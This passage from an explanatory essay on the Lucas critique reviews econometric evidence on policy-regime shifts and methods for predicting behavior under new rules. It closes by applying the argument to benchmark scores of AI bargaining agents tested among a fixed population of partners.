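|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.5 | 82 and 61 | Output | 2% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 1.5 | 82 and 61 | Inflation | 9% | 37–46% |
| 0.4 to 1.5 | 150 and 150 | Output | 3% | 9–11% |
| 0.4 to 1.5 | 150 and 150 | Inflation | 15% | 71–76% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 82 and 61 | Output | 6% | 11% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 82 and 61 | Inflation | 21% | 20–23% |

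Even the best version of the test misses the shift in the inflation equation more than half the time with a realistic amount of data. Unlike with the inflation equation, roughly doubling the data barely helps the test detect a shift in the output equation. Lubik and Surico suggest that the policy change may have had little effect on the output equation, which would leave little for the test to detect.

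These simulations assume that the critique is true, so they can't be evidence for it, but they do weaken the evidence against it. Much of the literature that Ericsson and Irons drew on consists of findings of "no break" from tests that would usually miss a break, and such findings are only weak evidence that no break occurred. It is less clear how much this problem affects their British result, because money demand is a different equation and the detection rates depend on the simulated economy.

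### Small shifts

Another explanation, less favorable to Lucas's supporters, is that the tests found no shifts because the shifts were small. Glenn Rudebusch argued this in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005). He also used artificial economies with forward-looking people, so the critique applied to them. When he changed the policy rule by amounts similar to those in American history, the reduced-form relations moved so little that they would probably look stable in real data. He argued that Lucas's theory is therefore consistent with both the changes in American policy and the apparent stability of the old equations.

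Eric Leeper and Tao Zha call a policy change "modest" if it doesn't alter people's behavior enough for an econometrician to detect. Economists can use the old equation for modest changes without much harm. This rule is awkward to apply because they have to judge in advance whether a proposed change is modest, and the old data don't show at what point a change stops being modest.

Rudebusch used a similar kind of model to Lubik and Surico's, and their disagreement depends a good deal on what American policy was like in the 1970s. If a central bank raises its interest rate by less than a point for each extra point of inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation rises. Spending then increases and pushes inflation up further, so inflation can rise just because people expect it to. The economy behaves very differently once the central bank's response is strong enough to prevent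 this. Lubik and Surico's figure of 0.4 puts the 1970s response below that level. Rudebusch adjusted the estimated response upwards to rule out such a weak response, so his policy change was less drastic.

A shift can also be important even when a test fails to detect it. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, the policy change cut the standard deviation of inflation by two-thirds, and a measure of how much inflation depends on its own past fell from 0.69 to 0.29. A central bank would care about both changes, yet its economists would generally have concluded from the standard test that the inflation equation was stable.

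Economists responded to Lucas by building models in which people explicitly look ahead, hoping that the parameters would stay stable when policy changed. In *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003), Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer compared some of these models with older equations based on past values. They found that the forward-looking models could be less stable and also fit the data worse. Lubik and Surico cite this work among the studies that relied on weak tests. Weak tests could explain why the older equations appeared stable, but they explain less convincingly why breaks did show up in the newer models. Lucas could still be right about why the old equations fail. The result shows only that including expectations in a model doesn't guarantee parameters that hold when policy changes, especially if the model describes those expectations badly.

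### What the Keynesians replied

The economists who had built the models Lucas attacked made some of these points long before anyone ran the simulations. Franco Modigliani, a leading Keynesian, said that his objection was "not one of principles, but of applications", as Goutsmedt and colleagues report. Malinvaud complained that Lucas's small models showed only a possibility, and that Lucas and his allies had not tested it despite repeated opportunities, such as the change in French wage-setting rules in the early 1980s. Robert Solow warned against technical discussions with Lucas and Sargent, comparing them to discussing cavalry tactics at Austerlitz with a man who claims to be Napoleon.

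Solow's remark was funny but gave no reason to think behavior had stayed the same. Malinvaud's request for evidence was fair, but it is a weaker defense of the old models, because if the usual test misses most shifts, a lack of evidence for the critique doesn't show that the models were safe to use.

A younger group of Keynesians also ran tests. Alan Blinder was the first, in 1979. He focused mainly on the stagflation of the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. Lucas's supporters blamed the stagflation on people changing their expectations in response to more inflationary policy. Blinder thought they had "put two and two together and jumped like lemmings to the wrong conclusion".

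Blinder's test used a Phillips curve in which inflation depends on unemployment and on a weighted average of past inflation, which stands in for the inflation people expect. If a more inflationary regime had changed how people form expectations, the weights should have changed too. In the 1988 version, he estimated the weights using data from 1955 to 1987 and found no statistically significant change.

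This conclusion has held up better for the 1970s than for the 1980s. Blinder used a standard type of test that performs badly when the size of the errors changes. Lubik and Surico later applied corrected tests to American data for 1960 to 2005 and found a break in the inflation equation in 1981. When they allowed for up to four breaks, they found no good evidence of a second. They also found only one break in the central bank's rule, in 1980. The corrected tests can miss breaks too, but they gave no sign that a change of regime around 1970 altered how inflation behaved.

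The Keynesians also had a different explanation for stagflation. After the first oil shock of October 1973, energy became much more expensive, which raised firms' costs and reduced what they could profitably produce. Prices therefore rose while output fell, even if no one's decision rule changed. Lawrence Klein, Robert Gordon and others accepted that their models had performed poorly in the 1970s, but thought they could fix them by including such supply shocks. This explanation has held up well, but it covers only one episode and doesn't show what would happen under an untried policy. A model can omit oil prices and also have coefficients that shift when the central bank changes its rule.

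### The American disinflation after 1979

A better test came when the United States deliberately changed its policy. Volcker took over the Federal Reserve in August 1979, and in October the Fed switched from targeting interest rates to targeting the money supply. Consumer prices were rising at more than 14 percent a year in March 1980. By the end of 1982 inflation was below 4 percent, but unemployment had reached 10.8 percent.

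In Lucas's model, disinflation reduces output only to the extent that it surprises people. The standard Keynesian models predicted a large loss of output because people's expectations would follow past inflation down slowly. The deep recession looked much more like the Keynesian prediction. The *sacrifice ratio* measures how much output a country loses for each percentage point by which it reduces inflation. Robert Gordon and Stephen King estimated it for the United States in 1982, and Goutsmedt and colleagues note that Gordon and King devoted an entire section to arguing that the Lucas critique was empirically irrelevant.

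But the recession isn't conclusive evidence, because Lucas's prediction was about a regime that people understand and believe in. American governments had promised to fight inflation before, so a union negotiating a three-year wage contract in 1980 could reasonably have doubted that this time was different, and waited to see whether the Federal Reserve would tolerate high unemployment.

Olivier Blanchard tested the behavioral equations directly in a 1984 paper. He took the Phillips curve from a large commercial model, as its builders had estimated it in 1978, and re-estimated it repeatedly, adding one year of data each time. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, the coefficients hardly changed, and Blanchard found little evidence that the new policy had directly affected the curve "at least until 1982". John Taylor's results for the same period suggested the opposite, but they were statistically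 weak and he was inclined not to trust them.

Blanchard interpreted this cautiously. Wage setters might not have changed how they formed expectations, or expectations might have had little influence on wages in the first place. A real change might also have gone undetected. A few extra years have little effect on an estimate that includes all the earlier ones. And average past inflation falls during a disinflation anyway, so an equation that uses it in place of expectations can keep fitting for a while even if people are paying close attention to the central bank.

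The other relation Blanchard studied, an equation from the Federal Reserve's model linking long-term interest rates to short-term ones, did shift. Someone lending money for ten years has to consider what short-term rates will be over that period, which depends on how the central bank will behave. Blanchard concluded that expectations in this market had changed and that the relation was very much subject to the Lucas critique. The same policy change altered one equation quickly and had no visible effect on the other for about three years. This makes some sense, since bond traders have a lot of money at stake and can act on a new opinion within minutes, while many workers and firms have to wait for contracts to expire.

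### Slope or expectations?

The disinflation is hard to explain with national data because unemployment rose while expected inflation was probably falling. Inflation could have dropped because it was very sensitive to unemployment (a steep Phillips curve) or because people came to believe that the Federal Reserve would keep it low.

Jonathon Hazell, Juan Herreño, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson separated these explanations in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (2022) by comparing American states. All states share one central bank, so a change in beliefs about long-run monetary policy affects them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expected inflation falls by 6 points everywhere, and that each point of unemployment lowers inflation by 0.3 points. Unemployment rises by 6 points in Michigan and 2 in Texas, or 4 on average. National inflation falls by 6 + 4 × 0.3 = 7.2 points. An economist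 who ignores expectations will divide 7.2 by 4 and conclude that each point of unemployment lowers inflation by 1.8 points, six times the true figure. But unemployment rises by 4 points more in Michigan than in Texas, and inflation falls by 1.2 points more, which gives the correct 0.3 points of inflation per point of unemployment. The change in expectations cancels out because it is the same in both states.

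Hazell and colleagues used state price data that begin in 1978 and found that the Phillips curve was already very flat in the early 1980s and has become only slightly flatter since. They concluded that the sharp fall in core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, happened mostly because people's expectations about long-run monetary policy changed.

This is about as close as the evidence comes to Lucas's Phillips curve example, in which the constant shifts but the slope does not. An economist who assumed that the 1970s slope would hold in the 1980s would have been roughly right, provided they had estimated it by comparing states. If they had also assumed that expected inflation would not change, they would have missed most of the disinflation.

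The state comparison measures the slope better than it measures expectations, because it cancels out whatever the states have in common, including shared expectations of inflation. The role of expectations is partly inferred from how much of the national fall in inflation the flat slope can't explain, although surveys of forecasters also showed expected inflation falling. The study also doesn't show that the Federal Reserve could have lowered expectations without a recession, because the recession itself may have lowered them.

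Lubik and Surico's corrected tests also fit the view that policy mattered. They date the break in the central bank's rule to the third quarter of 1980, in the inflation equation to the second quarter of 1981, and in the output equation to the second quarter of 1983. This is the order one would expect if policy changed first and behavior followed. However, estimated break dates are imprecise, and some economists attribute the calmer economy of the following decades to a run of smaller shocks. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, smaller shocks could reproduce the fall in volatility but not the apparent decline in inflation's dependence on its own past. The evidence seems fairly strong that American inflation behaved differently after the early 1980s and that policy was a large part of the reason. The evidence for a large shift in the output equation is much weaker.

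### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

American inflation fell from 9.1 percent in June 2022 to 3 percent a year later, while unemployment stayed below 4 percent. A sacrifice ratio estimated from the Volcker years would have predicted a serious recession, so the ratio was not constant across the two episodes.

Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard offered one explanation in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023). They found that most of the initial surge came from shocks to prices given wages, including jumps in commodity prices and shortages of particular goods. Long-run inflation expectations had also stayed close to the Federal Reserve's target. Much of the inflation could therefore fade as the shocks did, without a recession to convince people that the central bank was serious about reducing it. This fits the results of Hazell and colleagues and supports the old Keynesian argument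 about supply shocks.

Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson put more weight on the labor market in *It's Baaack* (2023). They argued that the Phillips curve is flat in ordinary times but steep when vacancies outnumber unemployed workers, as they did in 2022. If they are right, this is a problem for all the stability tests described above. An economist who had fitted a straight line to the quiet years before the pandemic would have seen it fail in 2021 and might well have concluded that people's decision rules had changed. But the line could also have failed because the economy moved to a part of the curve that the earlier data didn't cover, while everyone followed the same rules as before.

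## What stays the same when the rules change, and can it be estimated?

Stability tests look for shifts that have already happened, but a government considering a new rule wants to know what people will do under it. Economists have tried to predict this in three ways. Some estimate what people want and what they can do, then recalculate their behavior under the new rule. Others consider only policy changes small enough not to alter people's expectations. The newest approach combines people's measured responses to past policy surprises. Each approach depends on something different staying the same when policy changes.

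### Recalculating behavior

Lucas and Sargent recommended estimating preferences and technology, because a new tax rule seems unlikely to change how patient people are or how much a machine can produce. Sargent's investment equation is small enough to show the whole procedure. It gives the response to a one-point tax rise as a/(1 − gρ), where a is the effect of one year's tax, g is the weight of each year relative to the one before, and ρ is the persistence of tax changes. The economist does the following:

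1. Estimate ρ from the history of tax rates. Suppose it is 0.5.
2. Estimate from investment data how firms respond to a tax change. Suppose a one-point rise lowers the capital stock by 1.82 percent.
3. Work backwards to the parameters that describe firms. If g is 0.9, then a = 1.82 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.
4. Keep a and g, and put the new rule's ρ into the formula. If tax changes will now last longer and ρ will be 0.9, the predicted response is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 percent.

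Nobody has seen firms operate under the new rule, so the prediction depends on the theory being right. The investment data in step 2 give only one number, so g has to come from other data, such as interest rates. An economist who wrongly sets g at 0.8 will get a = 1.09 in step 3. These values fit the old data just as well, but they change the prediction in step 4 to 3.9 percent.

Economists now apply this procedure to whole economies using *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead under uncertainty and their decisions together determine prices and output. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) lists the Federal Reserve Board, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada, Sweden and Spain among the institutions then estimating such models. Economists often call the parameters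 of these models "deep", meaning that a change of policy should not alter them.

### Do the deep parameters drift?

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez doubted that the parameters were this stable. They fitted a DSGE model to 184 quarters of American data, from 1955 to 2000, on output, hours worked, consumer prices, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate and the price of investment goods. They first held every parameter fixed, then let selected parameters, one at a time, drift from quarter to quarter in a model where people know about the drift and plan for it.

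Some of the drift was in policy itself. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate response to each point of inflation was only slightly above one point for most of the period before the mid-1970s, but reached six points in one quarter of the early 1980s. This drift doesn't undermine the method, which is designed to handle changes in policy.

The drift in how firms set prices is a bigger problem. The model uses Guillermo Calvo's assumption that every firm has the same fixed chance each quarter of being able to rethink its price. With all parameters fixed, the estimated chance was about 9 percent, which implies an average wait of nearly 11 quarters. When the researchers let the chance vary, the estimated wait shortened quickly in the 1960s as inflation rose, and began to lengthen in the late 1970s. Over the whole period, the wait tended to move in the opposite direction to inflation.

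This makes sense if firms choose when to rethink their prices. If a firm leaves its price alone for a year, that price falls much further behind other prices when they are rising at 10 percent than at 2 percent. The "chance" of repricing is then a decision rule that depends on inflation, and therefore on monetary policy. An economist who keeps it fixed while changing the policy rule is repeating the mistake that Lucas found in the old models.

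Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez pointed out most of the weaknesses in this evidence themselves. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few observations. The model assumes that the typical size of economic shocks never changed, so it may have mistaken a change in volatility for a change in parameters. It also leaves out energy prices, which could have affected inflation in ways that look like more frequent repricing. The two economists took the drift mainly as a sign that the model describes price-setting badly.

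They also showed how a parameter can seem to drift when people's preferences haven't changed. In their example, the population consists of young workers and retired people living off savings, and every household is equally patient. If an economist models this population as a single person who lives forever, the estimate of that person's patience will change whenever the balance of young and old changes.

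In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010) studied the same problem on a larger scale. They built an artificial economy whose households differ in productivity and savings and can't fully insure themselves against bad luck. Each household either works a fixed number of hours or doesn't work at all. They simulated this economy under several combinations of taxes and transfers, added up the households' results into national totals, and fitted a DSGE model with one representative household to those totals.

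The simple model fitted the data well and, in a standard statistical comparison, beat a more flexible model that imposes less economic theory. However, it attributed more than half of the fluctuations in hours worked to changes in the household's preferences, although the researchers had deliberately excluded such changes from the artificial economy. Several of its estimated parameters, including average productivity and how strongly labor supply responds to wages, also varied with fiscal policy.

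The labor supply result comes from adding up different households. A small wage rise increases employment by drawing into work the households for which working was almost worthwhile, and how many of these there are depends on taxes and savings. Suppose a 1 percent wage rise draws in one household in a hundred under the old taxes and two in a hundred under the new ones. The representative household will appear to have become twice as responsive to wages, even though no actual household has changed its preferences.

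Chang and colleagues then used the simple model to predict the effects of tax changes, keeping its parameters fixed as the procedure requires. The prediction errors were substantially larger than the margins calculated from uncertainty about the parameters, so a policymaker who relied on those margins would have been much too confident.

But parameters can shift without ruining a model's policy advice. Chang and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Cogley and Yagihashi, who simulated firms that face a cost of changing prices and fitted a Calvo model to the results. Some of the fitted parameters changed with monetary policy, yet the policies the model recommended still worked well in the simulated economy. *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, a later version of the first paper, acknowledges that it isn't always feasible to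 model differences between households or firms explicitly. When it isn't, economists who use a highly aggregated model have to allow for the possibility that its parameters will shift.

### Regimes within regimes

Recalculating behavior also requires an assumption about what people believed before the change. Step 4 assumes that the new rule takes people completely by surprise and that they then expect it to last forever. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon objected that this is inconsistent. In their view, what the economist calls a change of regime is one event in a larger regime, to which people had already adapted.

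*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) summarizes a remedy that Cooley and his coauthors proposed. The economist assigns a probability to every rule the government might follow and treats a policy change as one outcome of that random process. People in such a model never regard a new rule as permanent, because they always allow for a return to the old one.

In Lucas's tax credit example, an economist who has studied only years without a credit will see its adoption as a new regime, while firms that know the credit comes and goes will see it as an ordinary event. A forecast that assumes the credit is unexpected and permanent will miss most of the jump in firms' desired capital stock.

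If the objection always held, there would be no changes of regime to analyze, since every new rule would be an action under some larger rule. It seems right about changes with precedents, like a tax credit that a legislature has granted and withdrawn before. It is less convincing for a policy that hardly anyone had thought about, because people can't have planned around a probability they never assigned.

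The American econometrician Christopher Sims also found once-and-for-all policy changes inconsistent, but he argued that regime changes are rare and that most policy actions are moves within a regime people already know. A central bank committee deciding whether to raise its interest rate by a quarter of a point, for example, is usually not choosing a new rule. The old statistical relations describe how people have responded to many such decisions, so they may predict the response to the next one well.

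### How small is small enough?

Sims's argument requires a way to tell when a series of ordinary policy moves will start to look like a new regime. Leeper and Zha call a policy change "modest" if it doesn't significantly alter people's beliefs about the regime, and they provide a measure for judging in advance whether a change is modest.

In their theoretical model, the money supply grows under one of two regimes. The low-growth regime lasts 30 years on average and the high-growth regime lasts 10. People can't observe the regime, so they infer it from how fast money grows each month. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think the low-growth regime is 20 times as likely as the other. For the next eight months, money grows at rates that are each 1.5 times as likely under the high-growth regime. Together these months shift the odds by a factor of 1.5⁸, or about 26, so people now think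 the high-growth regime is more likely. If they had instead seen a single month of growth at a rate six times as likely under the high-growth regime, the odds would still be about 3 to 1 in favor of low growth, and a few ordinary months would restore their confidence in the low-growth regime.

Leeper and Zha therefore divide the effects of a policy into two parts. The *direct effect* is what would happen if people's beliefs about the regime stayed the same. The *expectations-formation effect* is the additional effect of a change in those beliefs, which is the part that concerned Lucas. A standard linear model gives only the direct effect, so economists need to know when they can ignore the expectations-formation effect.

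The measure compares the direct effect of a proposed policy with the effects that policy surprises usually have. Let e₁, e₂ and so on, up to e_K, be the proposed surprises over the next K months, in units of their usual size. Let C₀ be the effect of a surprise on some variable, such as output, in the same month, C₁ its effect one month later, and so on. Then

modesty score = (C₀e_K + C₁e_{K−1} + … + C_{K−1}e₁) / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C_{K−1}²)

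Under the existing regime, this score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Leeper and Zha call a policy modest if the absolute value of its score is well below 2.

If every surprise has the same lasting effect, the C's cancel and the score is the sum of the surprises divided by the square root of the number of months. A central bank that tightens by half a typical surprise every month has a score of 1 after four months (2 divided by 2) and 2 after sixteen (8 divided by 4). A central bank that makes a single move of 1.5 times a typical surprise, with no further surprises, has a score of 1.5 in the first month and about 0.4 after sixteen. A small but persistent intervention is more likely to upset a linear model's predictions than a large but brief one, and Leeper and Zha found the same pattern in their model.

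They then applied the measure to American data from after the Second World War. Many of the interventions that the Federal Reserve routinely considers turned out to be modest, but they still changed the projected path of the economy enough to matter for the Fed's decisions.

A high score is only a warning, since people may hardly change their behavior if the two regimes are similar. A low score can also mislead, because the measure assumes that people learn about policy from what the central bank does. Leeper and Zha thought this was realistic for a public skeptical of official statements. But a credible announcement can change behavior while the score is still zero. In Lucas's consumption example, the household raises its spending as soon as the government announces a permanent supplement, before it has received any unusual series of payments.

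The bigger limitation is that the measure gives no prediction for policies that fail it. Economists learn not to trust the linear model for those policies, but a government planning a major reform still needs to know what will happen.

### Building a new rule out of old surprises

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, showed that under certain conditions economists can predict the effects of a new rule without estimating preferences or technology. For example, in Sargent's investment equation, a tax rise that firms expect to last one year lowers the capital stock by *a*. A rise announced today for next year alone lowers today's capital stock by *ga*, and one announced for the year after lowers it by *g*²*a*. Firms respond to a one-point rise under a rule with ρ = 0.9 as they would to a rise of one point now, 0.9 points announced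 for next year, 0.81 for the year after, and so on. An economist who has measured the response to each of these one-year rises can therefore add them up, in proportion to their size, to get the effect of a tax change of any persistence.

Interest-rate rules are harder because the interest rate and inflation depend on each other. McKay and Wolf explain their method with an example in which a rise in firms' costs pushes up inflation for two periods, after which everything returns to normal. Suppose each period is a year, and the central bank has always raised its interest rate by 2 points for each point of inflation. An economist wants to know what would have happened if it had raised the rate by 3 points instead.

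The economist has measured the effects of the cost shock and of two departures from the old rule. One is an unexpected tightening now. The other is an announcement now that policy will be tighter next year than the rule requires. The following numbers come from McKay and Wolf's small model with invented coefficients.

| Event | Interest rate, year 1 | Interest rate, year 2 | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 |
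|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shock under the old rule | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| One point of surprise tightening now | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| One point of tightening announced for year 2 | −0.625 | +0.5 | −0.3125 | −0.25 |
| Cost shock plus 0.8 points of each tightening | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A one-point tightening raises the interest rate by only half a point because inflation falls and, under the old rule, lower inflation means a lower rate. The announcement also lowers inflation in year 1, since people who expect tighter policy spend less and firms raise their prices by less. The central bank therefore reduces its rate that year.

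Now let u be the amount of surprise tightening and v the amount of announced tightening. The economist chooses them so that the interest rate is three times inflation in both years:

Year 1: 2.5 + 0.5u − 0.625v = 3 × (1.25 − 0.25u − 0.3125v)

Year 2: 2 + 0.5v = 3 × (1 − 0.25v)

The second equation gives v = 0.8, and the first then gives u = 0.8. The last row of the table shows the result, with an interest rate of 2.4 and inflation of 0.8 in both years. Solving the model directly with the new rule gives exactly the same numbers. People in the model respond the same way to the interest rates they expect, whether these come from a new rule or from the old rule with announced exceptions.

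An earlier method, by Sims and Zha, used only surprise tightening, with a new surprise each year. In the example, it requires a surprise of 1 in year 1 and another of 0.8 in year 2. The interest rate is again three times inflation in both years, but the method predicts inflation of 1 in year 1 instead of 0.8. People in year 1 still expect the old rule to apply in year 2, so the calculation leaves out the effect of expecting a tougher central bank. McKay and Wolf avoid this by putting all the surprises at the start.

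When the effects of a shock last for many periods, the method needs measured responses to policy announcements about each period. Nobody has this much evidence, so McKay and Wolf take whatever policy surprises economists have measured and choose the combination that comes closest to the new rule. They used two well-known series of American monetary policy surprises, one that moves interest rates briefly and one that moves them more gradually, to estimate how the economy would have responded to an unfavorable shock to investment technology under five alternative policies. The available surprises reproduced four of the policies quite accurately. They couldn't reproduce the fifth, a constant interest rate, because the rate still fell too much in the best available combination.

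These results were good partly because the investment shock was short-lived. A longer-lasting shock would require evidence on equally long-lasting policy surprises, which is much scarcer. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, have since re-examined the method and the problem of recovering the necessary shocks from data. Announced surprises are especially hard to isolate. The method needs cases where investors start to expect higher interest rates next year because they have learned that the central bank will depart from its rule, but they may instead expect more inflation and the usual response to it.

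### Where the method fails

McKay and Wolf's result depends on two conditions. The first is that the economy is linear, so that a policy surprise twice as large has twice the effect, whatever state the economy is in. This assumption is reasonable for comparing how strongly a central bank should react to ordinary shocks. It is less suitable for permanent changes such as a new inflation target, for which McKay and Wolf expect the method not to work. A move from 2 percent inflation to 6 percent, the subject of the original Phillips curve dispute, is one such change.

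The second condition is that policy affects people's behavior only through the path they expect for the policy instrument, such as the interest rate, and not through the rule that produces that path. Many models used by central banks and academic economists satisfy this condition. According to McKay and Wolf's *Supplement to "What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?"* (2023), so do some models in which people aren't fully rational, including one in which they pay too little attention to events in the distant future. Lucas's tax credit example also satisfies it, because firms care only about today's credit and the credit they expect next year.

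Lucas's own model of incomplete information does not. He published it in 1972, and his Phillips curve example is closely related to it. In that example, producers attribute a share s = τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any price surprise to local conditions, where τ² and σ² are the variances of the local and general parts. In the supplement, McKay and Wolf let the government adjust total spending by φ percent for each percent by which output is above normal. If β is 1, as in the earlier numerical example, this gives

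σ² = V / (1 + s − φs)²

where V is the variance of the random part of spending. The share s therefore depends on φ, which is part of the policy rule. With τ² = 1 and V = 2.25, s is 0.5 when the government ignores output (φ = 0). If it cuts spending by 1 percent for each percent of extra output (φ = −1), the general price level becomes more predictable and s rises to about 0.73.

An economist who measured responses to every possible spending surprise under the old rule would observe only producers with a share of 0.5. No combination of those responses can show how producers with a share of 0.73 would behave. The method can therefore avoid the Lucas critique in many modern models, but not in a model Lucas used to explain why output responds to inflation.

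McKay and Wolf's calculation also assumes that everyone understands the new rule as soon as it takes effect. In Leeper and Zha's model, people would have to watch the central bank's behavior for some time before they believed anything had changed. McKay and Wolf describe what happens once people believe in the new rule, and a government with little credibility may have to wait a long time for that.

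### Knowing only what the question requires

Economists can often make weaker assumptions if they ask a narrower question. McKay and Wolf note that Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters had already used responses to policy surprises to test whether a particular policy decision could have been better. This test works under quite general conditions because it concerns a single decision and doesn't require economists to predict behavior under a new rule.

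For many decisions, an economist doesn't need to know every structural parameter, only the combination of them that the proposed policy will leave unchanged. Marschak made this point in 1953 with his example of a firm that needs to know more when its tax rate is about to change, and Heckman later named it "Marschak's maxim".

In the investment example, suppose the government plans a tax rise that will last about as long as previous ones. The economist needs only the measured response of 1.82 percent, not a and g separately. If a reform will make tax changes last longer, the economist needs a and g separately, or measured responses to taxes announced for different years. If the reform will also change interest rates, firms may weight future years differently, so g may change too, and the economist needs to know what determines it.

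Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who had worked at the Cowles Commission, made a related point in 1962. As Leeper and Zha put it, a model identified with weaker assumptions is structural for a smaller class of changes. They accepted this trade-off in their own work on American data, where they identified only money demand and monetary policy and left everything else in reduced form.

The same reasoning applies to the drifting parameters in DSGE models. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found that the price-setting parameters varied less between 1988 and 2000, when inflation was low, than in earlier decades. A model that assumes a fixed chance of repricing may be accurate enough to compare two rules that both keep inflation near 2 percent, even if it would be badly wrong about a policy that might let inflation reach 10 percent.

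## How does the argument apply to an AI agent tested among other agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions such as placing orders or answering offers. Before releasing an agent that will deal with other agents, a developer can run it among a fixed set of them, the *test population*, and record a score. Once released, the agent meets a *deployment population*, whose members work for other people and may change their behavior after dealing with it. The developer wants to use the test score to predict results in the deployment population, much as economists around 1970 used equations estimated under one policy regime to predict behavior under another.

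The test population corresponds to the old regime because it determines what the agent has to respond to, and the deployment population corresponds to the new one. The benchmark score is the reduced-form relation. It combines the agent's decision rule with its partners' behavior, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is a real example of a fixed test population. Language models bargain with each other over supply contracts, and their prompts (the written instructions each model receives) stay the same throughout. The results include how often the models reach a deal, how many rounds they need, and how much of the possible gain they realize. The intended readers include firms deciding whether to let an agent handle some of their purchasing. These firms would also want to know whether their suppliers' agents will keep bargaining like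 the ones in the experiment.

### A bargaining agent

Suppose an agent sells goods for its owner, and each deal is worth 100 points. A partner offers the agent some of the points. If the agent accepts, the partner keeps the rest, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The agent accepts any offer of at least 30. Bargaining theorists call this limit a *reservation price*. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of haggling between language models, gives the example of a seller who can get $1.00 on the open market and so has a reservation price of $1.00.

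The test partners always offer 50. The agent accepts every time, so it earns 50 points per deal, and that is its benchmark score.

Partners in deployment keep records and experiment. A partner that knows the agent accepts 50 can find its exact threshold with six whole-number offers, roughly halving the remaining range each time: 25 (refused), 37 (accepted), 31 (accepted), 28 (refused), 29 (refused) and 30 (accepted). During the search, the partner earns 98 points less than it would by offering 50 six times. It then offers 30 and keeps 70, which makes up the difference within five more deals. The agent now earns 30 per deal, 40 percent less than its test score, although its rule hasn't changed.

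*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests this kind of learning with the roles reversed. The tested agent runs an online business for a simulated year and bargains repeatedly with suppliers, each of which has a hidden minimum price that stays the same across sessions. A supplier never accepts less than its minimum, so the minimum can't be higher than the lowest price the agent has paid that supplier so far. A competent agent opens the next session by offering that price or less. The suppliers in this benchmark can't change their minimums in response, but real suppliers could.

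Some agents make the search easy. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the small models GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini revealed their reservation prices early when they could exchange only numbers. Any price from $225,000 to $235,000 would have suited both sides, and these models consistently closed at $225,000, while humans settled around the midpoint. But partners may fail to use what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave language models information about the other side's preferences. The models represented those preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals. That failure does little to protect the agent in the example, because a partner's owner could program the six-offer search in a few lines of ordinary code.

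The developer could not have found the threshold in the test data, because every deal in the log shows only that the agent accepts 50. Agents with thresholds of 0, 30 and 50 would all produce the same log, however many test deals the developer ran. But once partners learn the thresholds, these agents will earn 0, 30 and 50. A developer choosing between agents with thresholds of 10 and 45 would see equal benchmark scores, even though the second agent will later earn more than four times as much as the first.

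An agent's *response function* describes how its behavior depends on what the other agents do. In this example, the agent refuses below 30 and accepts at 30 or above, but the test measured its response only at 50. Estimating Lucas's θ(λ) with data from a single regime has the same problem.

Test partners that made many different offers would reveal the threshold of 30, but not what the owner will do after noticing that earnings have fallen.

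### Three cases

Suppose the owner responds by raising the threshold to 45. Partners still offer 30 at first, so every deal fails until they search again and find the new threshold.

| Stage | Partners offer | Agent's threshold | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Partners learn the threshold | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Owner raises the threshold | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| Partners learn the new threshold | 45 | 45 | 45 |

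When the offer dropped from 50 to 30, the agent applied the same rule to a new input. Anyone who knew the rule could have predicted the result by entering 30 instead of 50. The old econometric models could handle such changes, since their users entered new tax rates and kept the response to taxes fixed.

Earnings drop from 30 to 0 because the agent's rule changed. The offer is still 30, but the agent now refuses it. An analyst who correctly predicted the offer but applied the old rule would have expected earnings of 30.

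Offers rise to 45 through *mutual adjustment*. The owner raised the threshold in response to the partners' earlier offers, and the partners are now responding to the new threshold. To predict the outcome, an analyst needs to know how each side's rule depends on the other's, and repeated adjustment may not settle. The outcome could also differ from the one in the table if the partners could earn 60 points by dealing with someone else. They would then leave rather than offer 45 and keep 55, and the agent would continue to earn nothing.

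Strictly, Lucas described only a changed rule and mutual adjustment. New inputs alone can still invalidate a prediction from a benchmark score, because a score contains less information than the equations Lucas criticized. An investment equation gives a response for every tax rate, though that response may be wrong under a new regime. A score of 50 is an average result against one set of partners, so it can't be used to work out what would happen if they offered 30.

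### Where the analogy is loose

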